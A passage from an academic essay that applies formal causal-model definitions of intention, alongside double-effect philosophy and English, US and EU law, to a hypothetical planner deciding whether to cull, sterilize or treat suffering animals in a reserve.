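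Treating the fishers as a single agent does not produce an intention to destroy the stocks either. If the group's utility is the sum of its members' utilities, overfishing scores −10 and everyone holding back scores 20. Since the group had a better option, it did not even intend to overfish under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. A different utility function might change that result, but ten people who each want a full catch may not share an aim that such a function could describe.

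## Deaths, prevented births and a smaller population as separate effects

A planner can intend a smaller population without intending any deaths. Suppose the law forbids every plan that kills animals. Sterilization then scores highest, at −1300. If 800 births were certain not to happen whatever the planner did, doing nothing would leave 200 animals and score −600, so the planner would not sterilize. It would also do nothing if the population were certain to be 200. Compared with doing nothing, it therefore intends both the prevented births and the decline, but it intends no deaths because its plan adds none.

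An agent can also intend deaths without intending a decline. Suppose a hunter shoots 800 of the animals, sells each carcass for 2 units and spends 50 units on the hunt, for a score of 1,550. If 800 animals were going to die anyway and he could sell the carcasses, he would stay at home and score 1,600, so he intends the deaths. If the population were sure to fall to 200 but he would get no carcasses to sell, staying at home would score 0 and he would still hunt, so he does not intend the decline. He may regret it, since it leaves him fewer animals to hunt next year.

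When the planner culls, it intends both the deaths and the smaller population, because the deaths are how the population falls. This assumes that an animal's death is what removes its suffering, which a defender of the planner could dispute.

### The claim that a cull aims only to end suffering

The defender might argue that the planner's objective is only to stop animals from suffering. An animal stops suffering as soon as it can no longer feel anything. The animal also dies, but the planner does not use its death to achieve that objective.

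One can build this defence into the causal model by separating the end of an animal's experience from its death. Let E be the number of animals whose experience the plan ends for good, and let D be the number it kills, with the equation D = E. Suffering depends on how many animals can still feel, so E replaces K in the utility function:

U = −(w(1000 − E − B) + 0.5E + C)

The number of living animals is now 1000 − D − B. The formula for U includes neither this number nor D. The cull ends the experience of 800 animals and scores −1050, as before.

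| Guaranteed effect | Score of doing nothing | Intended by culling? |
|---|---|---|
| End of experience for 800 animals | −1000 | Yes |
| 800 deaths | −3000 | No |
| Living population of 200 | −3000 | No |

If an intervention fixes only the deaths at 800, the model still has 1,000 animals feeling pain, so doing nothing still scores −3000. The planner would cull even if the deaths were guaranteed, and therefore does not intend them. Ward and colleagues' soundness theorem implies the same conclusion, because no path of arrows runs from the deaths to the planner's utility.

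The defence also implies that the planner no longer intends the decline in living animals, a conclusion its author may not want. The planner makes the same choice and expects the same results as before, and only the modeller's list of variables has changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same kind of result in the loop version of the trolley problem, where the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five people and the trolley will stop in time only if it hits the man on the loop. Their model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops, and the hit causes both the death and the stop. If the hit were guaranteed, the agent would not need to pull the lever. If only the death were guaranteed, the agent would still pull it, because otherwise the trolley would kill the five. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but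 not to kill him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the agent does intend the death in a simpler model that has no variable for the hit, where the death itself stops the trolley. They accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and suggest that the simpler model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

In the reserve case, this suggestion makes the verdict depend on how much the planner knows about physiology. A crude planner might not know that an animal can permanently lose all feeling and stay alive, as in an irreversible coma, while a more sophisticated planner would. The two could order the same cull for the same purpose, yet only the crude one would intend the deaths.

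In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. They conclude that an agent who diverts the trolley onto him does intend to kill him. But the ten would be just as safe if he were unconscious, so a modeller who added a variable for whether he could still set off the bomb could make his death unintended again.

### The terror bomber and the closeness problem

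An agent can nearly always describe its aim as something just short of the harm, so that the harm looks like a side effect. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*. In the standard example, from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a terror bomber attacks a city so that the enemy government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) explains that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the surrender. If they survived in deep shelters without the government knowing, his plan would work just as well.

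Very few plans strictly require anyone to be dead. McMahan warns that if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the doctrine of double effect will condemn almost nothing. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps his companions as the water rises. The companions have dynamite, and could argue that they want only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Foot finds this argument ridiculous but admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line.

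Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, and Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, both answer Bennett that the bomber has to make the civilians look dead somehow, and he does it by killing them. Delaney adds that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs. In a causal model, arrows run from the bombs to the deaths, then to the appearance of death, then to the surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed without the bombing, the government would surrender anyway, so the bomber intends the deaths by the guarantee test, even though he needs only the appearance.

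The same answer works for the cull if the animals stop feeling because they die. The causal model then has an arrow from death to the end of experience, and guaranteeing 800 deaths raises the score of doing nothing to −1000. In the defence of the cull, the arrow runs the other way, from the end of experience to death. We can't tell from timing which direction is right, because a bullet through the brain ends an animal's experience and kills it at practically the same moment.

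McMahan objects to the short answer because of what it implies about self-defence. He imagines someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Following Thomas Aquinas, many defenders of double effect hold that she can intend to stop her attacker without intending to kill him. But if the bomber kills as a means of making people look dead, then she apparently kills her attacker as a means of stopping him.

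The cull is a stronger case of intended killing than the defender's act. The defender can succeed without a death, because an attacker who survives with bad burns may no longer be a threat. But a badly wounded animal that survives is a worse outcome for the planner than one it never shot, because the wound adds to the animal's suffering. A nonfatal injury would serve the planner's purpose only if it left the animal permanently unconscious.

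Delaney also describes a case by Mark Johnston that the short answer does not cover. Enemy leaders in a fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian areas, and they will surrender if the screens show explosions. The explosions kill many people, but the deaths do not contribute to the surrender, because the leaders would see the same thing if everyone survived.

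Delaney holds that some effects are so close that a rational agent cannot intend one without intending the other. Exploding a nuclear weapon over a crowd and killing the crowd are close in this sense, and so presumably are shooting an animal through the brain and killing it. He prefers this approach to stipulating that anyone who makes something appear true, knowing that this will also make it true, intends it, because the stipulation adjusts the concept of intention to get a desired moral verdict. But he concedes that, to his knowledge, nobody has turned closeness into a precise standard, so his approach cannot help someone who sincerely doubts that two effects are close enough.

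### Causal and constitutive relations

*Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) reviews attempts to define closeness more exactly. One proposed definition is that an agent who intends an act under one description intends it under the others, so a doctor who intends to crush a fetus's skull also intends to kill the fetus. But diverting the trolley onto an ordinary side track is also an act of killing the man there, so this definition would make his death intended. Defenders of double effect usually want it to be a side effect.

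The philosopher William FitzPatrick looks instead at how two states of affairs are related. He argues that if an agent knows that one naturally *constitutes* the other, and does not merely cause it, the agent cannot intend the first and merely foresee the second. For example, given how trolleys affect bodies, a man's being in a trolley's path in a way that stops it constitutes his being hurt, whereas moving a switch merely causes the death of someone further down the line.

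By this test, the planner probably intends the deaths when it culls, because a shot through the brain ends an animal's experience and its life in a single step. In a different plan, the two could be merely causally related. If the planner sedated 800 animals for life, knowing that many would later die of infections, it could intend to end their experience and only foresee those deaths.

The test still requires some difficult judgments. A trolley's impact comes slightly before the injuries, so someone could insist that it causes them, and could say the same about a bullet. Simon Fitzpatrick notes that people who apply such a test in their moral judgments would need complex criteria for telling the two relations apart.

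William FitzPatrick's test may also count too many effects as intended. If 800 animals die and none replace them, their deaths constitute a decline of 800. The hunter knows this and intends the deaths, so the test seems to imply that he also intends the decline, although he gains nothing from it. One possible reply is that the deaths constitute a decline only because no other animals replace the dead ones, and the hunter does not intend this lack of replacement.

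Pruss changes what double effect forbids, not the definition of intention. In his example, a magnate will give billions to famine relief if someone shoots the first mammal they see in his zoo, and that mammal is the zookeeper. The shooter knows this but claims to have intended only to kill a mammal. Pruss thinks the claim is hard to refute, because the victim's being human does not help explain the shot. Pruss therefore asks what the shooter *accomplished*, meaning which actual event fulfilled the plan. The mammal's death fulfilled it, and that death was the zookeeper's, so the shooter accomplished the zookeeper's death, whatever description he had in mind.

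The culling planner likewise accomplishes 800 deaths if the permanent end of an animal's experience is the same thing as its death, but not if the end of experience only causes death, because Pruss treats a cause and its effect as distinct. He accepts that, for the same reason, someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley does not accomplish the man's death. The man's body absorbs the trolley's energy, which kills him, but only the absorption fulfils the plan. Pruss suggests condemning the act instead because it fulfils its plan by putting an innocent person in grave danger without his consent.

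Pruss also considers the theory that a person is distinct from the associated human animal and dies because the animal does. A killer could then claim to have accomplished only the animal's death. Pruss finds it obvious that the killer would still be a murderer, and counts this against the theory. The defence of the cull similarly separates an animal's life from its experience. In a causal model that uses one variable for both, the planner cannot intend one without the other, which is also what Pruss would conclude if the two were identical.

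### Harm through the victim's involvement

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) avoids the question of whether the terror bomber intends to kill. Quinn's version of double effect concerns *direct agency*, in which an agent deliberately involves its victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he wants his bombs to hit the civilians, even if he needs them only to look dead. A tactical bomber who destroys a military target, knowing that people nearby will die, has no use for those people, so his agency is indirect.

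The cull is direct agency because the planner wants the bullets to hit the animals. Sterilization is also direct agency, but it involves only the treated adults. The plan cannot involve the young that would have been born, because they do not exist. Under this approach, any harm from sterilization must be to the adults, such as stress or the effects of surgery, and the 800 prevented births are not themselves harms to any animal.

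Direct agency can be *opportunistic* or *eliminative*. In opportunistic agency, the agent benefits from the victim's presence. The terror bomber, for example, could not frighten the government without civilians to bomb. In eliminative agency, the victim's presence is a problem that the agent removes. The usual example is crushing a fetus's skull to save its mother. The cull is eliminative because the planner gains nothing from having animals in the reserve, and would score 0 if there were no animals and it spent nothing.

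Yet an animal in the reserve is not an obstacle to someone else's good, as the trapped fetus is to its mother's survival. The 3 units of suffering that disappear with each animal were that animal's own. This makes the cull look less like clearing an obstacle and more like euthanasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a doctor who injects morphine in order to hasten a patient's death with one who gives the same dose to relieve pain and only foresees an earlier death. (It adds that the belief that opioid pain relief tends to hasten death is mistaken.)

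The second doctor's morphine would relieve the patient's pain even if the dose did not shorten life. Treating disease in the reserve also relieves suffering without relying on death. The defender of the cull compares the planner to this doctor, but shots that left the animals alive would leave them suffering. Even if the cull aims to relieve suffering, it does so by killing the animals.

Eliminative agency also shows why we must word the test for direct agency carefully. Simon Fitzpatrick reads Quinn as asking whether the victim's involvement is causally necessary for the agent's goal, given the constraints of the situation. In the ordinary trolley case, the victim's involvement is not necessary, because the agent would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. If we applied the same reasoning to the reserve, the cull would look like indirect agency, because the planner would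 also do well if the animals had never been there. To avoid this, we have to take the animals' presence as given and ask whether the plan could work without doing anything to them.

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's distinction misclassifies some cases. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse. He knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Quinn's distinction counts Jack's agency as direct because he deliberately involves Sam in something that serves his purpose, and Sam dies as a result. But Jack only needs Sam to be elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues think his motives have the same structure as those of a bomber who foresees civilian deaths but does not use them as a means.

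Tightening the definition of direct agency, so that the harm must come from exactly the feature that serves the agent's purpose, would exclude the terror bomber's act as well as Jack's. Jack's purpose is served by Sam's absence from the library and the bomber's by the civilians seeming dead, and neither of these kills the victims. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn needs the notion of closeness he hoped to do without.

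A groundskeeper who chases deer off a lawn, knowing that lorries will hit them on the road, is in Jack's position. He needs the deer to leave, but he gains nothing from their deaths. The culling planner is in a different position if it cares about suffering wherever it occurs, because moving an animal off the reserve would not help if the animal kept suffering. Both are direct agents under Quinn's distinction, so the distinction cannot replace a test of whether they intend the deaths.

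Fischer and colleagues also doubt that the distinction matters morally as much as Quinn claims. To save valuable books from a bomb, someone might send an unsuspecting Mary to carry away the box that contains it, or move the bomb to the table where she is working. The first is direct agency and the second indirect, but they seem equally hard to justify. Defenders of double effect still use the distinction. McMahan calls Quinn's proposal the most promising in the literature, although he revises it, and *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) bases its own version of the doctrine on the same distinction.

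### Foreseen by-products of an intended process

In *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War*, Bronsther (2023) concedes that an agent might not specifically intend the deaths, but argues that this need not matter. Agents often intend a causal process with particular ingredients, not just its result. Bronsther holds that a foreseen by-product that comes directly from the intended process is morally equivalent to an intended outcome. The terror bomber's process consists of blowing up civilians, whereas the strategic bomber's consists of blowing up, say, a munitions factory in surroundings that happen to contain civilians.

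This explains why the proposed defence of the cull sounds evasive. The planner's method is to shoot animals, and their deaths result directly from the shooting, whether or not the model lists death separately from the end of experience. If the planner instead drained a wetland to grow crops, and animals died because they lived there, their deaths would be side effects, as in the strategic bomber case.

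However, the pain of dying also comes directly from the shooting, so under Bronsther's account those 400 units of pain would apparently be morally equivalent to something the planner intends, even though the planner would give something up to avoid them. Under the formal definitions, only the deaths are intended. Someone who adopts Bronsther's account could keep both results by treating "intended" and "morally equivalent to intended" as separate verdicts.

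Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, defends double effect more directly. He argues that philosophers have exaggerated the closeness problem and that the doctrine does not need a criterion of closeness. The short answer to Bennett gives this view some support, because it attributes an intention to kill to the original terror bomber without relying on closeness. But it does not help with Johnston's screens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of the problem has emerged.

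### Whether a population can shrink by itself

In the reserve model, the smaller population may also not be fully separate from the deaths and prevented births. The model treats deaths and prevented births as causes of the population's size, with the equation N = 1000 − K − B. But the population consists of the animals that have been born and have not died, so the equation is closer to an accounting identity than to a causal law. Once 800 animals have died and no others have replaced them, nothing more has to happen for 200 to remain.

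This matters because the guarantee test sets the population to 200 while the planner does nothing, which leaves K and B at 0. If no animal can enter or leave the reserve, and nothing else changes the starting number, this intervention is arithmetically impossible. Interventionists, who explain causation through what would happen under interventions, exclude such models with a condition that the philosopher James Woodward calls *independent fixability*. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting all the others to any of theirs.

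Relocation would make the three variables independent. Let M be the number of animals that move out, with a negative number for arrivals:

N = 1000 − K − B − M

Deaths, prevented births and population can now vary separately, with movement accounting for any difference. "N = 200 with no added deaths or prevented births" could mean that 800 animals have left the reserve. It could also mean that the reserve would have held only 200 animals without the plan, or that a hard winter killed 800. K excludes those winter deaths because it counts only the deaths that the plan adds.

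The choice between these meanings affects the verdict if the planner counts the suffering of all 1,000 animals, wherever they are. The cull scores −1050, so the planner intends the decline if doing nothing scores −1050 or higher.

| Meaning of "the population is 200" | Score of doing nothing | Decline intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve would have held only 200 animals anyway | −600 | Yes |
| A hard winter kills 800, as painfully as the cull would | −1000 | Yes |
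| 800 move to a place where they do not suffer | −600 | Yes |
| 800 move to a place where each suffers 3 units | −3000 | No |

In the relocation cases, the planner gives up the cull only if each relocated animal suffers no more than 0.5625 units in its new home, the amount of pain and expense the cull adds per animal. If the animals suffer as much elsewhere as they did in the reserve, the planner intends the deaths but not the decline in the reserve's population. Its goal is fewer suffering animals in the world, and moving them does not achieve that.

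When a planner manages an entire species, relocation cannot change the total number of animals. That number can fall only through more deaths or fewer births, so the modeller has to drop one of the three variables (deaths, births or population), and population is the natural one to drop. The culling planner then intends deaths, the sterilizing planner intends prevented births, and "population decline" is a name for their combined effect. Intending a decline still does not imply intending to kill, because the decline can consist entirely of prevented births.

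### A rule for choosing the variables

Independent fixability also shows a weakness in the defence of the cull. To show that the planner did not intend the deaths, we had to suppose that 800 animals were dead while all 1,000 continued to suffer. No intervention could produce that situation, because a dead animal cannot feel anything, even though a living animal can stop feeling.

The loop trolley case does not have this problem, because the trolley could hit the man without killing him, or he could die of a heart attack before it reached him. The terror bomber's variables are also separable, because people can seem dead while alive or die unnoticed. The bomber still intends the deaths, since his plan relies on them to make people appear dead.

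One possible rule is to give two effects separate variables only if each could occur without the other, and otherwise to treat them as values of a single variable. For each animal in the reserve, that variable would have three values:

- alive and able to feel;
- alive but permanently unable to feel;
- dead.

The cull moves 800 animals from the first value to the third, and under the guarantee test the planner again intends their deaths. If the planner instead sedated the animals for life, it would intend them to have the second value.

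An agent can intend a means even if it would accept a substitute. A person who drives to work intends to drive, even if they would be just as glad to take the train. Similarly, the planner can intend the deaths of the 800 animals even though a permanent, painless coma would serve its objective equally well. A defender could object to this using Bennett's point about the terror bomber, but the possibility of a substitute shows only that death is not the planner's final goal.

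The rule gives the expected answers for the reserve. The planner intends deaths when it culls, prevented births when it sterilizes, and both when it removes habitat. The decline in the reserve is a separate effect only if the number of animals there could change other than through deaths and births. The verdict does not depend on how much the planner knows about comas, because the rule is based on what could happen rather than what the planner can imagine.

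It does not settle Johnston's case. Explosions and deaths can each occur without the other, so they need separate variables, and no arrow runs from the deaths to the leaders' screens. If the deaths were guaranteed without any explosions, the attackers would still need to set off their weapons to make the leaders surrender. By the guarantee test, the attackers do not intend to kill anyone. Someone who finds this unacceptable has to add a judgment of closeness to the causal model, or condemn the attack for a reason other than an intention to kill.

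## Deaths that are foreseen, nearly certain or welcome

The cull reduces the population by killing animals. An agent can also choose a deadly plan for reasons unrelated to the deaths, and a planner that minimizes suffering may even score higher because of deaths it did not aim at.

Suppose the planner treats the disease with a drug that poisons 20 animals. Like the harmless treatment in the original table, the drug costs 100 units and lowers average suffering from 3 to 2. It leaves 980 animals, which gives

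U = −(2 × 980 + 0.5 × 20 + 100) = −2070

The harmless treatment scores −2100. The drug scores 30 units higher because each death prevents the 2 units of suffering the animal would have had and adds only half a unit of pain.

| Guaranteed effect | Do nothing | Harmless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3000 | −2100 |
| 20 deaths | −2950 | −2070 |
| Average suffering of 2 | −2000 | −2100 |

Suppose the planner's only alternative is to do nothing. It would give up the drug if the animals were sure to get better anyway, but it would still use the drug if 20 of them were sure to die anyway. It therefore intends to improve their health and does not intend the deaths. The deaths are *welcome*, meaning that they raise its score, but they are not part of its reason for using the drug.

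Suppose the harmless treatment is also available and the planner still picks the drug. If 20 animals were certain to die anyway, the harmless treatment would score −2070, the same as the drug. A tie is enough under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, so the planner intends the deaths when the drug is compared with the harmless treatment. It does not intend the better health, which either treatment would produce. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the planner intends both the deaths and the better health.

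As with the cull, the verdict depends on the reference set, but here the two verdicts can describe different situations. A planner with only one drug accepts 20 deaths to treat the disease, whereas a planner that also has a non-lethal drug at the same price has chosen the lethal one.

The planner can also intend welcome deaths if there are enough of them. With K deaths, the drug scores −2100 + 1.5K. If K is 66 or less, guaranteeing the better health is enough to make the planner do nothing, because the deaths alone would not make up for the 100 units that using the drug takes off the score. If K is 67 or more, they would, and the planner would give healthy animals the drug just to kill some of them. Only guaranteeing both the deaths and the better health would then make it do nothing, so it intends both.

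Kamm's tests count more heavily against the planner, even for 20 deaths. The planner would value the drug 30 units less if it did not kill, which is some reason to prefer a drug that does. If the 20 animals survived, the planner would accept a free offer to kill them. It would also refuse a free antidote, which a vet who regretted the deaths would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plausible versions of double effect require agents to minimize the harm they foresee. The planner fails that requirement whether or not it intends the deaths.

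### Acting because an effect will occur

A plan can also be worthwhile only because a harm will occur, even if the agent does not aim at the harm. Kamm's bombing case, in which grief keeps a community from rebuilding a military facility, is an example. Kamm distinguishes acting *because* an effect will occur from acting *in order to* produce it, and she bases her *doctrine of triple effect* on this distinction. Liao (2008) sets out and criticizes her argument in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

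Kamm's main illustration is a party whose hosts want to have fun but would not hold it if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help, so they go ahead. They hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

As Kamm points out, the removal test wrongly implies that the hosts intend their friends to feel indebted, because they would cancel the party if nobody were going to feel that way. The guarantee test gives Kamm's answer, that the hosts intend only the fun. Suppose the fun is worth 10 units and cleaning up alone is worth −15. If their friends were sure to feel indebted even without a party, the hosts would still hold it, because cancelling would lose the fun and leave no mess to clean up. If the fun were guaranteed without a party, they would have no need to hold one.

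Kamm applies the same reasoning to the loop version of the trolley problem. On her account, the agent diverts the trolley to stop it from hitting the five people from the front. Diverting it creates a new problem, because the trolley would come round and hit them from behind if the man on the loop didn't stop it. The agent therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

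Liao finds this implausible. The trolley is just as deadly to the five if it hits them from behind, so the agent's aim is surely to stop it from hitting them at all, and hitting the man is how the agent achieves this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also separates the loop case from the party case, since it implies that the agent in the loop case intends to hit the man. The guests' indebtedness is useful only once the party has made a mess, whereas hitting the man solves a problem that existed before the agent acted.

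The deaths in the reserve are more like the hit than the indebtedness. The animals were suffering before the planner acted, and each death reduces that suffering whatever else the plan does. To count as a triple effect, a death would have to solve a problem that the plan itself had created and otherwise be of no use to the planner.

Kamm supports her view of the loop case with the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for intending a result. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about, tries another way if one fails, and avoids intentions that conflict with it. An agent who diverts the trolley need not do any of this, and could even try to pull the man off the track afterwards.

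Liao replies with the case of a guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest knows that the enemy is fatally allergic to nuts, and passes the tray. He never looked for a way to kill his enemy and would not try another if the enemy left the nuts alone, but he clearly intends to kill him. Unwillingness to take further steps is therefore weak evidence that someone did not intend a death.

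Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally. He imagines someone who invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but would not do so unless he expected the friend to insist on paying. The host does not invite his friend in order to make him lose money, but he still seems to be taking advantage of him. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) argues that the distinction does matter morally, because whether an action is permissible depends partly on how it shapes the agent's character.

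That paper also defends a strict definition of intention, under which an agent intends its end and everything it believes is in the causal sequence leading to that end. The drug's 20 deaths cause some of the reduction in suffering, so this definition appears to count them as intended even when the only alternative is to do nothing.

### Oblique intent

Ashton's example of the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The man knows that the explosion will kill everyone on board. He would still need the explosion to get the money even if those people were going to die anyway, so the definitions of direct intent imply that he does not intend to kill anyone. Criminal law cannot excuse every harm that was not part of the defendant's purpose, so it uses *oblique intent* to cover side effects that are almost certain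 to follow.

Ashton adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Let Y be a result that the agent directly intends by doing a, and let C be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends a separate side effect X if at least one of these conditions holds:

(a) P(X under a) > C

(b) P(X and Y under a) / P(Y under a) > C

Condition (a) concerns how likely the side effect is if the agent acts, and condition (b) concerns how likely it is if the agent also gets the result it wants. He gives a matching pair of conditions for influence diagrams.

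The second condition matters when a plan is unlikely to succeed, because without it people could escape responsibility by using unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, so condition (a) fails for any high threshold. But if the bomb explodes and the owner collects the money, the passengers are certain to be dead, so condition (b) holds whatever the threshold.

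We can apply the same conditions to starvation in the reserve. Suppose the planner uses the harmless treatment, but the food may run out because healthy animals eat more. If it runs out, 50 animals starve, each suffering 6 units before it dies. The treatment then scores −2300 instead of −2100. These deaths are unwelcome, but the planner still prefers the treatment to doing nothing. It does not directly intend them, because guaranteeing them would lower the score of doing nothing from −3000 to −3150.

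| Situation | Chance of starvation | Chance if the treatment works | Obliquely intended if C = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment always works; food usually runs out | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Treatment always works; food sometimes runs out | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Treatment works 30% of the time; food then always runs out | 0.3 | 1 | Yes |

In the last row, the planner's expected utility is −2860, so it still treats the animals. The overall chance of starvation is the same as in the row above, but here the planner cannot achieve its goal without the deaths. The result in the first row depends on the threshold C, which Ashton leaves open. If C were 0.99, the planner would not obliquely intend deaths with a 95% chance of occurring.

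Neither condition refers to the agent's utilities, so oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent. Under condition (a), one need not identify which result the agent wanted. But for the same reason, the conditions cannot distinguish welcome deaths from unwelcome ones. The drug's 20 deaths are certain, so the planner obliquely intends them, just as it obliquely intends the pain of dying when it culls.

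Read literally, condition (a) includes too much. If 50 animals were certain to starve in a harsh winter whatever the planner did, the probability of their deaths would exceed any threshold, and the planner would obliquely intend them. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* avoids this by requiring that the action, or the action together with the intended result, cause the side effect. The conditions also cover trivial effects. Ashton notes that the aircraft owner, who would otherwise have gone shopping, obliquely intends not to go shopping.

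Another exception concerns people who are trying to prevent the harm. The legal scholar J. C. Smith imagined a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the fire would be fatal. Smith argued that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result cannot obliquely intend it.

### Requirements for a definition suited to algorithms

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* also lists twelve requirements, which Ashton bases mainly on criminal law. The table compares them with Ward and colleagues' Definition 6, which covers only direct intent.

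| Requirement | Does Definition 6 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent is aware of the result, or could be | Yes, because it uses the agent's own causal model |
| The agent could have acted differently | Yes, because it compares alternative policies |
| The agent acts and does not merely wish | Yes, because it tests the policy the agent follows |
| The action causes the result | Yes, in the agent's own model |
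| The agent foresees the effect of its action | Yes |
| A directly intended result may be unlikely | Mostly, but minimality can exclude an unlikely setting |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Yes, with suitable variables and alternatives |
| Near-certain side effects can be obliquely intended | No |
| Results of future actions require commitment to those actions | Yes, if the agent chooses one policy at the start |
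| Causation and foresight depend on the agent's own view | Yes |
| The verdict reflects what the agent intended when it acted | Partly, because later events determine the setting |
| Intention does not depend on success | Partly, for the same reason |

Under the requirement about unlikely results, an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still kills intentionally if he hits his target. An English case supports the requirement about means. A man bribed a mayor, and the court found that he intended to corrupt a public official even though his purpose was to expose corruption. By the same reasoning, a wish to reduce suffering does not make the deaths in the cull unintended.

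Ashton also gives his own definition of direct intent, which requires that the agent had a choice, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The aim can be *implicit*, which requires only that some other available action was foreseeably less likely to cause the result.

This last clause seems too broad. Under it, the owner of the aircraft implicitly aimed at the passengers' deaths and directly intended them, because leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill them. Yet Ashton uses the same deaths as his example of oblique intent. The planner would likewise directly intend the starvation deaths, even if its objective counted heavily against them. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of how courts work, since we can infer an intention to harm from the fact that someone fired a loaded gun at another person's head. This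 is a good reason to treat the choice as evidence of an aim, but a weaker reason to count every avoidable effect as one.

### How certain the law requires a death to be

English courts have disagreed about how likely a death must be before a killer counts as intending it. In Hyam, a woman burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. Three of the five judges in the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld her murder conviction, each using a different standard. One required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk.

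In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords set a stricter standard. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, which fractured the baby's skull and killed him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the necessary intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords ruled that this direction blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

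Under the Woollin direction, jurors may find the intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. The court accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal expert might therefore not be guilty of murder, since the terrorist may not have been virtually certain that anyone would die. The terrorist could still be convicted of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

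The Court of Appeal said in *EWCA Crim 1391* (2004) that the direction fills a gap in the rare cases where a defendant did not aim to kill or cause serious injury. Ashton still gave it as the accepted direction in 2021. Its wording resembles his condition (a), because it requires that death was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions. Taken literally, it would not cover the bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. A Home Office draft bill that Ashton quotes covers such cases because its test is what would happen if the defendant succeeded.

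The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, separates *purpose* from *knowledge*. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A person who consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk is *reckless*. The code therefore classes the insurance bomber's killings as knowing and an assassin's as purposeful, whereas English law can treat both as intentional.

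These rules were written for human victims, but EU law uses a similar concept for wild animals. The Habitats Directive requires member states to prohibit the deliberate killing of certain protected species. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a killing is deliberate if the person intended it or at least accepted that it might happen. The European Commission argued that a Spanish permit to catch foxes with snares involved the deliberate capture or killing of otters, but the court dismissed the action, according to the environmental news site edie. The court also required the Commission to prove that otters were present in the area, not merely that they might be.

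The following table applies each standard to the reserve, supposing that the victims fall under its protection.

| Deaths | English law of murder | Model Penal Code | Habitats Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in the cull, as a means | Intended | Purpose | Deliberate |
| 20 from the drug, certain and with no harmless alternative | Jury may find intention | Knowledge | Deliberate |
| Starvation at 0.95 | Probably not intended | Knowledge or recklessness | Probably deliberate |
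| Starvation at 0.3 | Not intended | Recklessness, if the risk is unjustifiable | Probably deliberate |

The starvation deaths are probably deliberate under the directive, but this depends on what it means for a planner to accept a possibility, which is unclear. A planner that calculates expected utility considers every outcome it thinks possible. If going ahead after this calculation counts as acceptance, the planner deliberately causes any death it foresees, however unlikely. A court might require something more, such as a failure to take reasonable precautions.

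The directive also covers killings that are not deliberate. A judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, quotes a provision that requires states to monitor the incidental killing of protected animals and prevent it from significantly harming the species. According to another judgment on InforMEA, the ban on destroying breeding sites and resting places applies even to acts that are not deliberate. A planner that removed a protected species' habitat could therefore break the law whether or not it intended the deaths.

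### How moral views affect judgments of intention

Courts often rely on jurors' ordinary understanding of intention, but moral views can influence that understanding. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a programme that he knows will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he does not care about the environment. Most participants said he harmed it intentionally. In another version, where the programme helped the environment and he was just as indifferent, most said he did not help it intentionally.

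The guarantee test gives the same result in both versions. The chairman would still approve the programme for its profits if the environmental effect were certain to happen anyway, so he intends neither the harm nor the help. The formal definitions therefore do not match how people use the word "intentionally". They come closer to what people mean when they say someone did one thing *in order to* achieve another, the wording Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in their trolley experiment.

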